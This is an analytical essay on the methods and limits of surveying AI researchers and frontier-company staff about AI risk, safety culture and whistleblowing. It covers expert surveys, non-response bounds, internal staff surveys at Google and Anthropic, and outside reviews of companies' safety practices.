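Suppose a reporter initially thinks there is a one in five chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that Altman offered to slow down alongside rivals, and that an attendee is ten times as likely to report the remark if Altman made it as if he did not. One attendee's report multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 4, or about 71 per cent. A report from a second attendee who also heard the remark raises them to 100 to 4, or about 96 per cent. If the second person only heard about it from the first, the probability stays at about 71 per cent. These figures are the same whether OpenAI has 450 employees or 4,500.

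This is why good reporters ask how a source knows, because "two people who attended" is stronger evidence than a dozen people who only heard about it. Bloomberg had already reported the same meeting, which strengthens the account only if Bloomberg's sources were different people. Documents are better still. The Vox articles on OpenAI's exit papers needed few sources because the reporter had the papers.

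Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that investigative reporting and objections from staff have achieved a lot for the modest effort put into them. Wiblin says companies respond partly because many of their staff want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear that staff will see them as the villains and leave. Wiblin is campaigning for more such work, and campaigners tend to choose successes as examples. But OpenAI's exit papers fit the argument, because embarrassment made the company back down long before any regulator acted.

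Even an accurate witness who saw a manager cancel one safety test can establish only that it happened, and perhaps who decided and what reason they gave. Finding out whether the company usually cancels tests takes records of every test, or a survey of many people who would know.

### Engineers who saw the risk but could not act

Academic interviewers publish more about their methods than reporters do, and usually look for patterns in what people describe. Alessia Vlasceanu, a doctoral researcher in Manchester, held in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports the results but not the number of engineers interviewed. None of the four sectors is specific to frontier AI, so the study shows what can happen to engineers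 in ordinary companies and applies to OpenAI or Anthropic only by analogy.

The engineers readily named problems with the systems they built, such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and results that nobody could explain. Many also described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce. They blamed deadlines, commercial pressure, tick-box compliance and a reward system that favoured speed. Vlasceanu calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency", and says that raising concerns hurt the engineers professionally.

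Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The engineers often regarded the questions in ethics guidelines as outside their ability or responsibility, because each of them built one component of a system that many others also worked on. On a questionnaire, an engineer who thinks safety is somebody else's job and one who asked for a safeguard but didn't get it would both tick "took no action". A company that wanted them to act would have to assign responsibility to the first and give authority to the second.

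The explanation in the Manchester study comes from the engineers themselves, and people tend to credit their own conscience and blame their surroundings. Engineers who agree to an interview about ethics also probably care about it more than most. Vlasceanu's conclusion that more individual training would make no difference therefore goes beyond the evidence, since the study did not compare trained engineers with untrained ones or interview their managers. The obstacles the engineers described are more credible, because they came up in quite different industries.

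A few dozen interviews are enough to discover what obstacles engineers face, but far too few to estimate how common each one is. If one engineer in ten would blame the reward system, and researchers interview 25 engineers at random, there is a 93 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) that at least one will mention it. But an estimate of the share of engineers who hold a view, based on the same 25 people, could be wrong by about 20 percentage points either way. Real studies are less reliable still, because their interviewees are not selected at random. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) partly made up for its small sample by supplementing 25 interviews with ethics workers at technology companies with observations at industry workshops, which let the researchers compare what people told them with how they behaved among colleagues.

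*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of conversations with people in AI safety, acknowledges that everyone interviewed already took the existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. It also warns that interviews go out of date, since people might have changed their minds before publication, which was usually one to four months after the interview and in one case a year. In 2026 a much shorter delay could have mattered. Someone interviewed in June would not have known about the Hugging Face hack, which by September was one of the main things staff wanted to talk about.

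The Manchester researchers plan a larger survey of engineers to test their findings. They can build its answer options from reasons engineers gave in their own words. They can also ask separately whether respondents noticed a problem, whether they thought it was theirs to fix, and whether anyone gave them the authority to fix it.

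## Expert surveys in which company staff are a minority

Research groups' surveys of AI experts have been far larger than any survey of insiders, and some of the experts worked at frontier companies. The organisers asked about AI in general and seldom about anyone's employer, so answering carried less risk than answering AIWI's survey does. They also published much more about their methods than AIWI or Movchan has. But company staff are a small or unknown share of most of these samples.

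### Fifty safety practices

In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked experts what companies should do to limit the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. It invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55.4 per cent) answered. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues summarise the results in *New Survey* (2023).

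Respondents rated 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2 per cent agreed with each statement, and a majority agreed with every statement but one. Ninety-eight per cent thought companies should assess a model's risks before releasing it, test it for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. The least popular idea, telling rival companies before releasing a powerful model, still scored above zero.

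At least 12 of the 51 respondents, or 24 per cent, worked at AI companies. GovAI listed the 33 participants who agreed to be named. Eleven gave Google DeepMind as their employer, one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI. The 18 who withheld their names may include more company staff.

GovAI published its data but withheld the demographic details and written comments to protect respondents. The list of participants shows that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind took part, for example, but not how Phuong answered. Without the demographic details, nobody outside GovAI can use the public data to check the comparison between company staff and everyone else.

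Company staff supported the practices most strongly, with an average score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. The gap between company staff and each of the other groups was statistically significant overall, but not on any single statement. The small size of the groups could explain this. If 20 company staff and 15 academics rated one statement, with a typical standard deviation of, say, 0.9, their averages would have to differ by about 0.6 to be significant. Averaging each person's 50 ratings removes much of this random variation.

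GovAI chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so its company respondents were probably the employees most likely to favour strict safety rules. The result therefore doesn't show that company employees in general wanted such rules. The survey also asked what companies should do, so a respondent could strongly agree that companies should commission audits while knowing that their own employer had not done so.

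Some of the wording made agreement easy. The statement that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" ranked 16th of the 50. Two people who disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough could both have strongly agreed with it.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts' website describes the latest round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 round.

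The fullest news account of the AI Impacts survey is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in a leading journal. It received 2,052 answers, a response rate of about 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

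Respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very large numbers.

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of this question. The first had no further conditions, the second specified that the cause was people's inability to control AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years. The 1,489 answers across the three versions had a mean of 18.2 per cent. Fifty-one per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

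The respondents are published researchers, most of whom may never have worked at a frontier company. The AI Impacts team thinks company researchers are probably under-represented, because their employers have been publishing less at the six venues. Portfolio and SMARTmania also covered the results, but neither breaks them down by employer. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts compared industry with academia and found medians of at least 5 per cent in both groups, but "industry" includes any firm whose staff publish AI papers.

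The answers were also about 21 months old when they appeared, so they predate the improvement in models during 2025 and 2026.

### What UCL's researchers worried about most

A survey by a team at University College London (UCL) gave a very different impression. In June and July 2024, for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from a list of about 165,000 who had recently published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words, rather than asking for a probability.

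Of the 3,718 who wrote something, only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. Larger shares named malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). On a separate question, 87 per cent said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

The UCL team sorted free-text answers into 51 categories, so none was likely to be very large. The team counted "existential risk" separately from "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent), though AI Impacts' question would cover much of what people meant by all three. Together they come to at most 8.4 per cent, and probably less, since the team could put one answer in up to three categories. That is still fewer than the nearly 25 per cent who mentioned some form of harmful or careless use.

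In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team's main coder, describes reading thousands of the answers and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Karanam also says the 3 per cent figure was about the same in industry and academia.

The two surveys don't contradict each other. A researcher may think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI eventually destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns in a similar order to UCL's. When asked about scenarios for the next 30 years, 83 per cent found it substantially or extremely concerning that AI could make false information easier to spread, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Either survey is misleading if readers see only "10 per cent chance of extinction"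 or "3 per cent worry about extinction".

### The dispute over framing and funding

Question framing, which includes wording, order and answer format, can strongly influence what people say, as AI Impacts' results show. When it asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2042. When it asked when all occupations could be automated, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so most of the 56-year gap probably comes from how people understood the questions. The AI Impacts team says it doesn't know why the gap is so large.

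Critics think the extinction question has a similar problem. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that many of the 2023 questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some asked respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Dietterich read the questions and declined to answer. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered but later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty.

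Grace responded to many of these objections in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing extinction mentioned as an example. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but considers them still useful, because many people had assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the answers disprove this.

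A harder objection is that the percentages may depend on how the question is asked. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The resulting extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages. AI Impacts replies that this has been seen only once, and that people who meant a tiny probability would have typed 0 or 1 per cent instead of 5. That is reasonable for people who already had a number in mind, but less convincing for those who had never considered the question and may have chosen 5 or 10 per cent because it sounded small.

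Critics have also questioned AI Impacts' funding, some of which came from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in the field object to the movement setting the agenda.

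Grace says there is little incentive to please funders because money for this work has been easy to find. Much of the money raised goes to respondents, who receive about $50 each, and it would make little sense to spend about $100,000 reducing bias and then introduce it deliberately. In 2022 Grace also sent invitations with different logos, which got similar response rates. This is good evidence that nobody paid for a particular result, but it doesn't show whether people who already thought extinction important were more likely to choose it as a survey subject.

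The same is true of the UCL team, which called the 3 per cent a "corrective" to the field of AI safety. Its survey asked for only one worry, which guaranteed that most people would leave out most of their concerns. But the team also reported that researchers and the public chose the same top three harms, though it had predicted that their opinions would differ markedly.

The teams also disagree about whose method is better. Grace criticised UCL's response rate as 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for AI Impacts in 2023. The UCL paper reports 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3 per cent of those invited finished it, and 4.3 per cent gave answers that the team analysed. UCL paid nobody, which probably explains part of the gap with AI Impacts. Grace also pointed out that UCL had excluded a fifth of its completed surveys, but AI Impacts removed 23 per cent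 of its answers in the 2024 round. Neither exclusion is suspicious, because UCL removed people who hadn't confirmed their consent and AI Impacts removed people it should never have invited.

### Worst-case bounds

The two groups' arguments about response rates matter because so many people didn't answer, and the result can depend heavily on who does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a question about extinction was in the 40 to 60 per cent band. The median was 5 per cent among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The wording and timing differed slightly, but people who attend such an event probably come because the subject already concerns them.

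The non-response formula gives the size of the bias if we know what the people who didn't answer think. If we don't, we can still work out the lowest and highest possible values of the true figure. Suppose 10 per cent of those invited answer and half of them say yes, so yes answers make up 5 per cent of everyone invited. The true share is 5 per cent if all the non-respondents would have said no, and 95 per cent if they would all have said yes.

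In general, if a share *r* answers and a share *p* of them says yes, the true share lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The range is always as wide as the share that didn't answer, and inviting more people doesn't narrow it. Here are the ranges for the three surveys:

| Survey | Share of those invited who answered | Result among answerers | Possible range among everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
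| Schuett and colleagues | 55% | 98% say companies should assess risks before release | 54% to 99% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | About 10% | 51% see at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment | 5% to 95% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 3.7% (open question) | 3.4% name existential risk as their main worry | 0.1% to 96% |

GovAI's 51 answers are enough to show with certainty that a majority of the 92 hand-picked people it invited agreed, but that result applies only to those 92 people. The other two surveys received thousands of answers, but without further assumptions they can't show that a majority of the people they invited agreed.

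The extremes are implausible because they assume that all non-respondents hold the same opinion. It is more useful to calculate how much non-respondents would have to differ from respondents to change the conclusion. If only a quarter of the researchers AI Impacts invited saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the share among non-respondents would have to be about 22 per cent, less than half the 51 per cent among respondents.

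### Assumptions that narrow the range

Researchers can check for non-response bias by comparing the known traits of people who answered with those of people who did not. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did this for the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most groups answered at similar rates. Women made up about a tenth of those invited but answered at about 66 per cent of the average rate, so they were under 7 per cent of respondents. Even if women's and men's answers differed by 20 percentage points, correcting for this underrepresentation would change the overall figure by only about 0.7 points.

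People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also answered less often, and those who did answer gave higher risk estimates, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate. Such corrections assume that, within each group, the people who answered think like those who didn't. But a woman who ignored the email because she found the subject silly may think about it very differently from a woman who answered.

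AI Impacts has better evidence against the suspicion that people alarmed about extinction were especially keen to take part. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as the whole sample, so it is unlikely that people who were already very worried produced the result. This doesn't show what the 85 per cent who never answered thought, and some of them, like Dietterich, stayed away because they disliked the questions.

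Worst-case reasoning works much better for people who drop out partway through. In 2023, about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. AI Impacts assumed that the missing 5 per cent were the least worried of all, and that the least worried 5 per cent of the rest had skipped the last extinction question. Under these assumptions, the median answer was still 5 per cent.

Following up a random sample of the people who did not answer narrows the range further. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 people, and 50 of the 100 who answer say yes. They then pick 60 of the other 900 at random and pursue them with phone calls and larger payments. Forty-eight now answer, and 12 say yes. Depending on how the 12 who still refuse would have answered, between 20 and 40 per cent of the 60 would say yes. Applying that range to all 900 and adding the original 50 puts the true share of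 the 1,000 between 23 and 41 per cent. The range shrinks from 90 points to 18, although chance variation in a sample of only 60 adds about ten points at either end.

AI Impacts has only very weakly tested whether people who decline its surveys differ from those who answer. In 2024 it gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could explain why, and 12 used it. Two of them said they declined because they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace has suggested paying some respondents much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ from the others'.

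An easier way to guess at the views of people who never answer is to look at late answers. If 60 per cent of those who answer the first email say yes, but only 50 per cent of those who answer after one reminder and 42 per cent after a second, the share among people who never answer may be lower still. This assumes that they are like late answerers, only busier or less interested, which could easily be wrong at an AI company, where some people stay silent out of fear. Repeated reminders might also feel like pressure to a nervous employee, and when the survey is anonymous it is hard to send them only to people who haven't answered.

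### What researcher surveys can tell us about insiders

Even a perfect survey of published researchers would miss most insiders. Sales, security and product staff don't publish papers, and many company researchers no longer do. In UCL's sample, 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23 per cent included people in government as well as industry.

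An overall result also gives almost no information about a small group within the sample. If 3 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents worked at frontier companies, the published 51 per cent who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster could include all of those staff or none of them. The figure for everyone else would be 49.5 per cent in the first case and 52.6 per cent in the second.

Neither survey asked whether a manager had cancelled a test or what happened to a colleague who complained, and academics could not have answered those questions about the companies. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that researchers' views may become harder to hear as companies, which have reasons to be secretive, take over more of the field.

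The surveys are more useful for comparison. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called a 10 per cent chance of extinction absurdly high, but that was also the median answer published researchers gave to a somewhat broader question in 2024. His fears are therefore not limited to company staff. Geoffrey Irving's estimate of 50 per cent is unusual even among researchers, since it is higher than those of at least half of them and probably more than three-quarters.

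Expert surveys also give some context for Movchan's claim that 72 per cent of AI workers would support a pause. AI Impacts asked which speed of AI development would make respondents most optimistic, and 34 per cent chose slower, 34 per cent faster and 29 per cent the current speed. Opinion may have changed since 2024. In Cybernews's October 2026 survey, 30.4 per cent of researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech.ro. Nearly half expected AI to have a good effect in the long run.

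Company and university researchers who answered the same questions differed only modestly. In the UCL survey, people in firms were more likely than those in universities to worry most about hype (7 per cent against 4) and jobs (9 against 7). They were also more likely to think the public worried too much about AI's risks. Beliefs about AGI seemed to matter more. Five per cent of researchers who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of the others. Frontier companies may attract people who expect AGI, so an insider survey should ask about that belief before attributing differences in answers to working at the company.

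If an insider survey copied AI Impacts' exact wording, the gap between insiders and other researchers could be more reliable than either group's result alone. For example, worried people might be more likely to answer both surveys, adding ten points to each result. Figures of 45 per cent for insiders and 35 per cent for other researchers would then both be too high, but the ten-point gap would be correct. If fear also kept some worried insiders from answering, the insider figure would fall and the measured gap would be too small.

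## Surveys that AI companies run on their own staff

A frontier company has a full list of its employees, which outside researchers lack. It can invite every employee to a survey, send reminders, see which teams have answered least, and ask the same question again a year later. It can also compare what staff say with its own records. But staff have little reason to believe a promise that management won't look up who said what, because the employer owns the laptops and the network, usually controls the survey account, and decides who gets promoted.

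A high response rate doesn't help if people hide their views. If every employee answers and 40 per cent distrust the leadership, but half of those say otherwise, the survey will show 20 per cent distrust, which is 20 points too low. Fear can also distort trends. If 10 per cent distrusted the leadership the year before and one in ten of them hid it, that year's survey showed 9 per cent. Recorded distrust has then risen by 11 points, while actual distrust has risen by 30.

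Fast hiring can hide a fall in trust. Suppose 80 per cent of a company's 1,000 staff trust the leadership. A year later only 60 per cent of them do, but the company has hired 4,000 more people, 95 per cent of whom trust the leadership. The overall figure rises to 88 per cent. The company can see the fall by splitting the answers by start date, but an outsider who sees only a leaked total cannot.

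### Googlegeist

Google's annual staff survey, known internally as Googlegeist, covers pay, leadership and company culture (Estrada, 2022, *Google finds pay is a pain point*), as well as diversity and company values (Lodewick, 2022, *‘Googlegeist’ survey reveals employees aren’t happy with pay*). Google shares the results internally, and staff have passed some of them to reporters.

The best-known leak is of Google's 2018 survey. NDTV carried Bloomberg's account of the questions about chief executive Sundar Pichai, and Business Insider reported the previous year's figures for confidence and pay. The last row of the table comes from Estrada's article on Google's January 2022 survey.

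| Question | Year before | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that Pichai's team can lead Google effectively | 92% (2017) | 74% (2018) | −18 points |
| Inspired by Pichai's vision | 88% (2017) | 78% (2018) | −10 points |
| Satisfied with pay | 64% (2017) | 54% (2018) | −10 points |
| Think their pay is competitive | 58% (2021) | 46% (2022) | −12 points |

The 74 per cent confidence figure was the lowest in six years. The other 26 per cent includes neutral answers, which Google counted together with negative ones. The two pay questions seem to have been worded differently, so the 64 and 46 per cent in the last two rows don't form a single series.

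9to5Google's *Googler dissatisfaction with leadership growing according to internal survey* reports that 89 per cent of employees took part, so the worst-case range is narrow. Between 66 per cent of all employees (if no non-respondents had confidence in Pichai's team) and 77 per cent (if all of them did) had confidence in it. The same calculation for AI Impacts' survey of researchers gave a range of 5 to 95 per cent. If turnout was also 89 per cent the year before, the earlier figure for Google was between 82 and 93 per cent, and confidence fell by at least 5 points whatever the non-respondents thought.

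The calculation assumes that people answered honestly. Frightened staff would have claimed more confidence than they felt, so the level of 74 per cent may well be too high. The drop of 18 points is easier to believe, because fear is a poor explanation for a fall in confidence.

9to5Google connects the drop with a year of controversies over Project Maven (work for the US military), Project Dragonfly (which concerned China) and Google's handling of sexual harassment. Pay may have contributed too, since satisfaction with it fell in the same survey. But confidence in the leadership fell nearly twice as far, so pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

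Harvard's *Googlegeist*, a critical essay on the survey, calls it anonymous but easy to game. Staff who are angry about one decision can mark the leadership down on every question, and staff who like their manager can do the opposite. Angry staff who did this would exaggerate a fall in confidence, whereas fear would not. The essay also criticizes Google for doing little with the 2018 results. Pichai kept his job, and the one notable change it credits to him was scrapping TGIF, the weekly meeting where staff could question management. If staff conclude that their answers change nothing, later surveys may measure that resignation as well as their opinions.

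It is unclear whether the survey was strictly anonymous. Google could have calculated the 89 per cent response rate by dividing the number of responses by its headcount, without recording who had answered. It could also have kept a name with each response and limited who saw it, which would have made the survey confidential rather than anonymous. Staff had no way to tell which it had done, so cautious ones would have answered as if someone could identify them.

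Leaked results probably come from bad years, because reporters are more likely to cover an 18-point fall in confidence than a two-point rise. The published figures also cover Google as a whole and predate Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023. They can show how an employer tracks trust over time, but they are of little use for judging how DeepMind's staff feel now.

### Anthropic's survey of its engineers

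Anthropic did not offer anonymity when it studied how its own staff use AI. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, and it published the results that December (Anthropic, 2025). It also released the questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*. The first of the 24 questions is "Name", and later ones ask for the respondent's team and start date.

The company had a full staff list but chose not to survey everyone on it. The researchers posted the survey in several internal chat channels and received 68 responses. They also picked 20 varied teams from the organisation chart and messaged five to ten people in each. Of the 207 people they messaged, 64 (31 per cent) responded, bringing the total to 132. The researchers interviewed the first 53 people who responded, who were presumably among the most eager to take part.

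On average, respondents said they used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 59 per cent of their work and that it made them 50 per cent more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28 and 20 per cent. They estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. More than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work to Claude.

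The questionnaire makes these averages less exact than they look. Respondents chose from bands such as 40 to 60 per cent, and 14 per cent of them picked the top band for productivity, "more than 100 per cent". If Anthropic counted those people as 100 per cent more productive, its average would be 14 points lower than if it had counted them as 200 per cent. The comparison with the previous year is also inexact, because staff estimated their past use of "Claude/other AI tools" but their current use of Claude alone. The published 28 per cent for Claude for the previous year therefore includes rival products, and the true growth in Claude's share was probably larger.

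Anthropic itself listed most of the study's other weaknesses. People with strong opinions about Claude were more likely to answer. Staff had to remember how they worked a year before, and because their answers were not anonymous, they may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product. The company also cited METR research in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. It recommended collecting data anonymously in future studies.

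The company could check some answers against its own records, which no outsider could do. It found that engineers merged 67 per cent more code changes per day after adopting Claude Code, its programming tool, and it analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using the tool. These records support the claim that staff were getting more done, although a count of code changes isn't a measure of productivity either. An employer could similarly test answers about trust, for example by comparing the number of staff who say they would report a concern with the number of reports it receives.

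Some staff were frank despite giving their names. One described the job as "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job", and others worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. But these worries were about the technology, and Anthropic's leaders discuss such worries in public too. None of the 24 questions is about managers, retaliation or safety decisions, and none comes from the standard scales for psychological safety. The study shows that staff will criticise AI under their own names, but it doesn't show whether they would criticise Anthropic.

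Anthropic has also polled small groups of staff about what its newest models can do and reported the answers in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each model. These answers can affect whether the company must apply stricter safeguards, so an engineer who wants the model released on time has a reason to judge it less capable. Anonymity would protect someone who gave an unwelcome answer but wouldn't remove that motive.

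### The survey that xAI stopped mentioning

In an August 2025 risk framework, xAI (2025) listed information that it "may publish", including a survey of employees' "views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as new capabilities and benchmark results. This wording did not commit xAI to publishing anything, and the company apparently never released any survey results.

The survey would have covered beliefs about AI, not working conditions at xAI. It could still have been useful, because forecasts of benchmark results can be checked, unlike forecasts about extinction. If xAI had asked its staff every year what score the best model would reach in twelve months, readers could have learned whether insiders predict better than outsiders.

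In the same framework, xAI said it would let employees report breaches of it anonymously, with protection from retaliation. xAI (2025) kept both items in its December version. xAI (2026) included neither in the version that took effect on 30 June. That version mentions "employee escalation" as one of several ways of noticing an incident but doesn't promise anonymity to staff who escalate. xAI may still have an anonymous channel, but the framework no longer commits it to one.

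The change matters to anyone relying on older ratings of the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. For risk culture, which includes whether a company encourages staff to speak up, xAI and Anthropic each scored 50 per cent, while eight of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less. xAI's score was probably due in part to its promise of anonymous reporting. Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do.

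### When the company answers for its staff

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sends AI companies a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index. It includes 16 questions on whistleblowing, a topic AIWI's survey also covers, but each company gives a single set of official answers. FLI sends each company a personal link that colleagues can share while they agree on the wording. Companies can skip questions, and FLI publishes their responses in full.

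The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, and five of the companies returned the questionnaire. The table shows those five and xAI, which had answered the year before.

| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Answer about its whistleblowing policy |
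|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | Public policy on breaches of its safety framework, and a broader internal one |
| OpenAI | C | C | Public policy |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | No changes since last year |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Policy not public, but summarised in its code of conduct |
| Z.ai | D− | F | No changes since last year |
| xAI | F | F | Did not return the questionnaire |

Alibaba Cloud received a D− overall, and DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. None of the three returned the questionnaire.

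Public disclosure has improved slightly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found a fully public whistleblowing policy only at OpenAI, and published fragments at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the same round, xAI told Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to its employees. That reason would justify hiding nearly any such policy, and it overlooks contractors and former staff who might want to know whether the policy protects them.

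FLI asked whether policies protect staff who go to outsiders, such as regulators, journalists and campaign groups, when internal channels fail. One company chose the strongest option, "Full", but added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law. The note does not extend that protection to staff who speak to journalists.

FLI also asked whether employment or exit agreements contain clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. Only two of the five companies answered. OpenAI said that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures but not internal reports or reports to regulators, and that it uses non-disparagement clauses only where both sides agree to them. The other company said it had no such restrictions. Google DeepMind and Z.ai had skipped the whole section by reporting no changes.

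Even accurate answers describe a policy and not the experience of working under it. Both companies that answered the question on anonymity said that staff could report anonymously with technical protections. But about 55 per cent of AIWI's respondents in 2025 did not know of a policy that their employer claimed to have. FLI's panel thought Meta's policy was reasonably good on paper, but that the company had weakened it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and stifling dissent in other ways.

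Companies also have a reason to answer, because engaging with the questionnaire is one of the 37 things FLI grades. This helps explain why the answers read as if lawyers wrote them, though it doesn't make them false.

### Reviewers who can ask staff directly

Compliance reviews, in which an outside firm checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, could combine access to the company's staff list with independence from the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to run such reviews and treats self-censorship by staff as one of the main obstacles.

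Most of the causes they list also affect other surveys of insiders: fear of retaliation, a sense of futility, money and confidentiality agreements. They add that a team may keep quiet together when all its members gain from a release or a rising company valuation.

They also identify a legal risk for the employer. If a review shows that a company knew about a possible harm and did not respond properly, the finding could help prove negligence in court. The same would apply to an internal survey. If a company asks 2,000 staff whether they have seen a safety test cut short, it may receive 300 written answers that it then has to act on, so its lawyers might prefer that it not ask about safety.

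Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting systems or surveys, and private interviews "designed to be credibly anonymous". Such interviews, like AIWI's, can be confidential but not anonymous. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that management explain exactly what the confidentiality agreements allow, which would help with any survey and take very little effort.

A reviewer is especially well placed to ask about specific events. Suppose the framework requires a meeting after each release about the model's safety case, the documented argument that it is safe enough. The company's calendar can show that the meeting was scheduled, but an anonymous survey of the 30 people who should have attended can show whether it happened and whether anyone could raise an objection. If 27 of them answer, the worst-case range, which allows for any answers from the other three, is 10 points wide.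 The company supplies the list of 30 and never sees the answers, as with the trusted intermediary who checks signatories to an open letter.

With so few people, the reviewer could safely publish little beyond the totals. The reviewer is also not fully independent, because the company pays the fee. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors who want to keep a large client may be too lenient. Employees who know this may trust an auditor little more than they trust their own personnel department.

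A review may not involve questioning staff. Homewood and colleagues set out three levels of review, and the cheapest relies on documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, which they say give no insight into safety culture or staff experience. Staff interviews begin only at the middle level. Companies could also keep the findings secret, because the disclosure options range from publishing a detailed report to not announcing that a review took place.

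### Embedded assessors

In the autumn of 2026 two companies gave outsiders longer and closer access. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR had access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each publishes independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

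METR had already tried a shorter version of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when it spent a month assessing the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and had to approve any non-public information before METR published it.

These arrangements are more generous than the usual terms for outside testers. OpenAI told FLI that results from pre-release testing fall under a non-disclosure agreement or need its approval, and that it has the final say over what its system cards include. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of testers' findings. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks they scored included a promise to let outside evaluators report without interference.

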